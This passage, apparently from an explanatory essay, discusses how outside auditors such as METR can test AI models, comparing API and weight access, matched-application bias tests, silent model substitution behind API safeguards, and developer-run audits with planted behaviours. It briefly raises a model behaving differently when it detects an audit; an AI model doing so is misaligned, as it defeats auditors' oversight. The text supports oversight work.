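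OpenAI's closest published counterpart is its research on persona features, which included causal tests but studied models that the researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

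### What outside auditors can test

Outsiders usually have much less access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, the evaluation organisation METR assessed how well the model could carry out AI research. METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model, and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on API access and some information from the company. In both cases METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

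This was enough for METR's purpose of making a preliminary judgement about capabilities. A feature audit would require more access, because an auditor cannot search or ablate a model's activations through an API that returns only text.

| Access | Can locate features | Can test use | Can test changed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, one version | No | No | No |
| API, both versions | No | No | No |
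| Weights, one version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights, both versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

API access is still useful for testing behaviour. An auditor can send the hiring model matched applications that differ only in gender and measure whether its decisions differ. With access to both versions, the auditor can measure whether fine-tuning widened the gap, much as peralice compared Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Such a test can prove discrimination without any knowledge of features, but it can't show which features are responsible or whether the model would behave differently if it detected the audit.

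The public interface may not return answers from the model under test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards on Claude Fable 5 made the API refuse some prompts, while in the Claude Code programming tool another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The answers did not mention the switch, so testers had to search the logs for it. An auditor who missed it would measure a mixture of two models.

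Outsiders can audit open-weight models much more thoroughly. Wu and Che could search Qwen's activations for political features and steer against them without the developer's help. But to test whether a particular stage of training changed how the model uses a feature, an outsider also needs the checkpoint from before that stage, and a developer may publish only the final weights.

A developer that won't release weights could run the experiments for an auditor. The auditor would specify the inputs, metrics, controls and checkpoints in advance, and the developer would return the result of every run. To check that the code works, the auditor could include models with planted behaviours without telling the staff who run the experiments. The audits would have to continue after release, since a later update can change how a model uses its features. Jiang and colleagues propose auditing mobile-network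 models again after each update.
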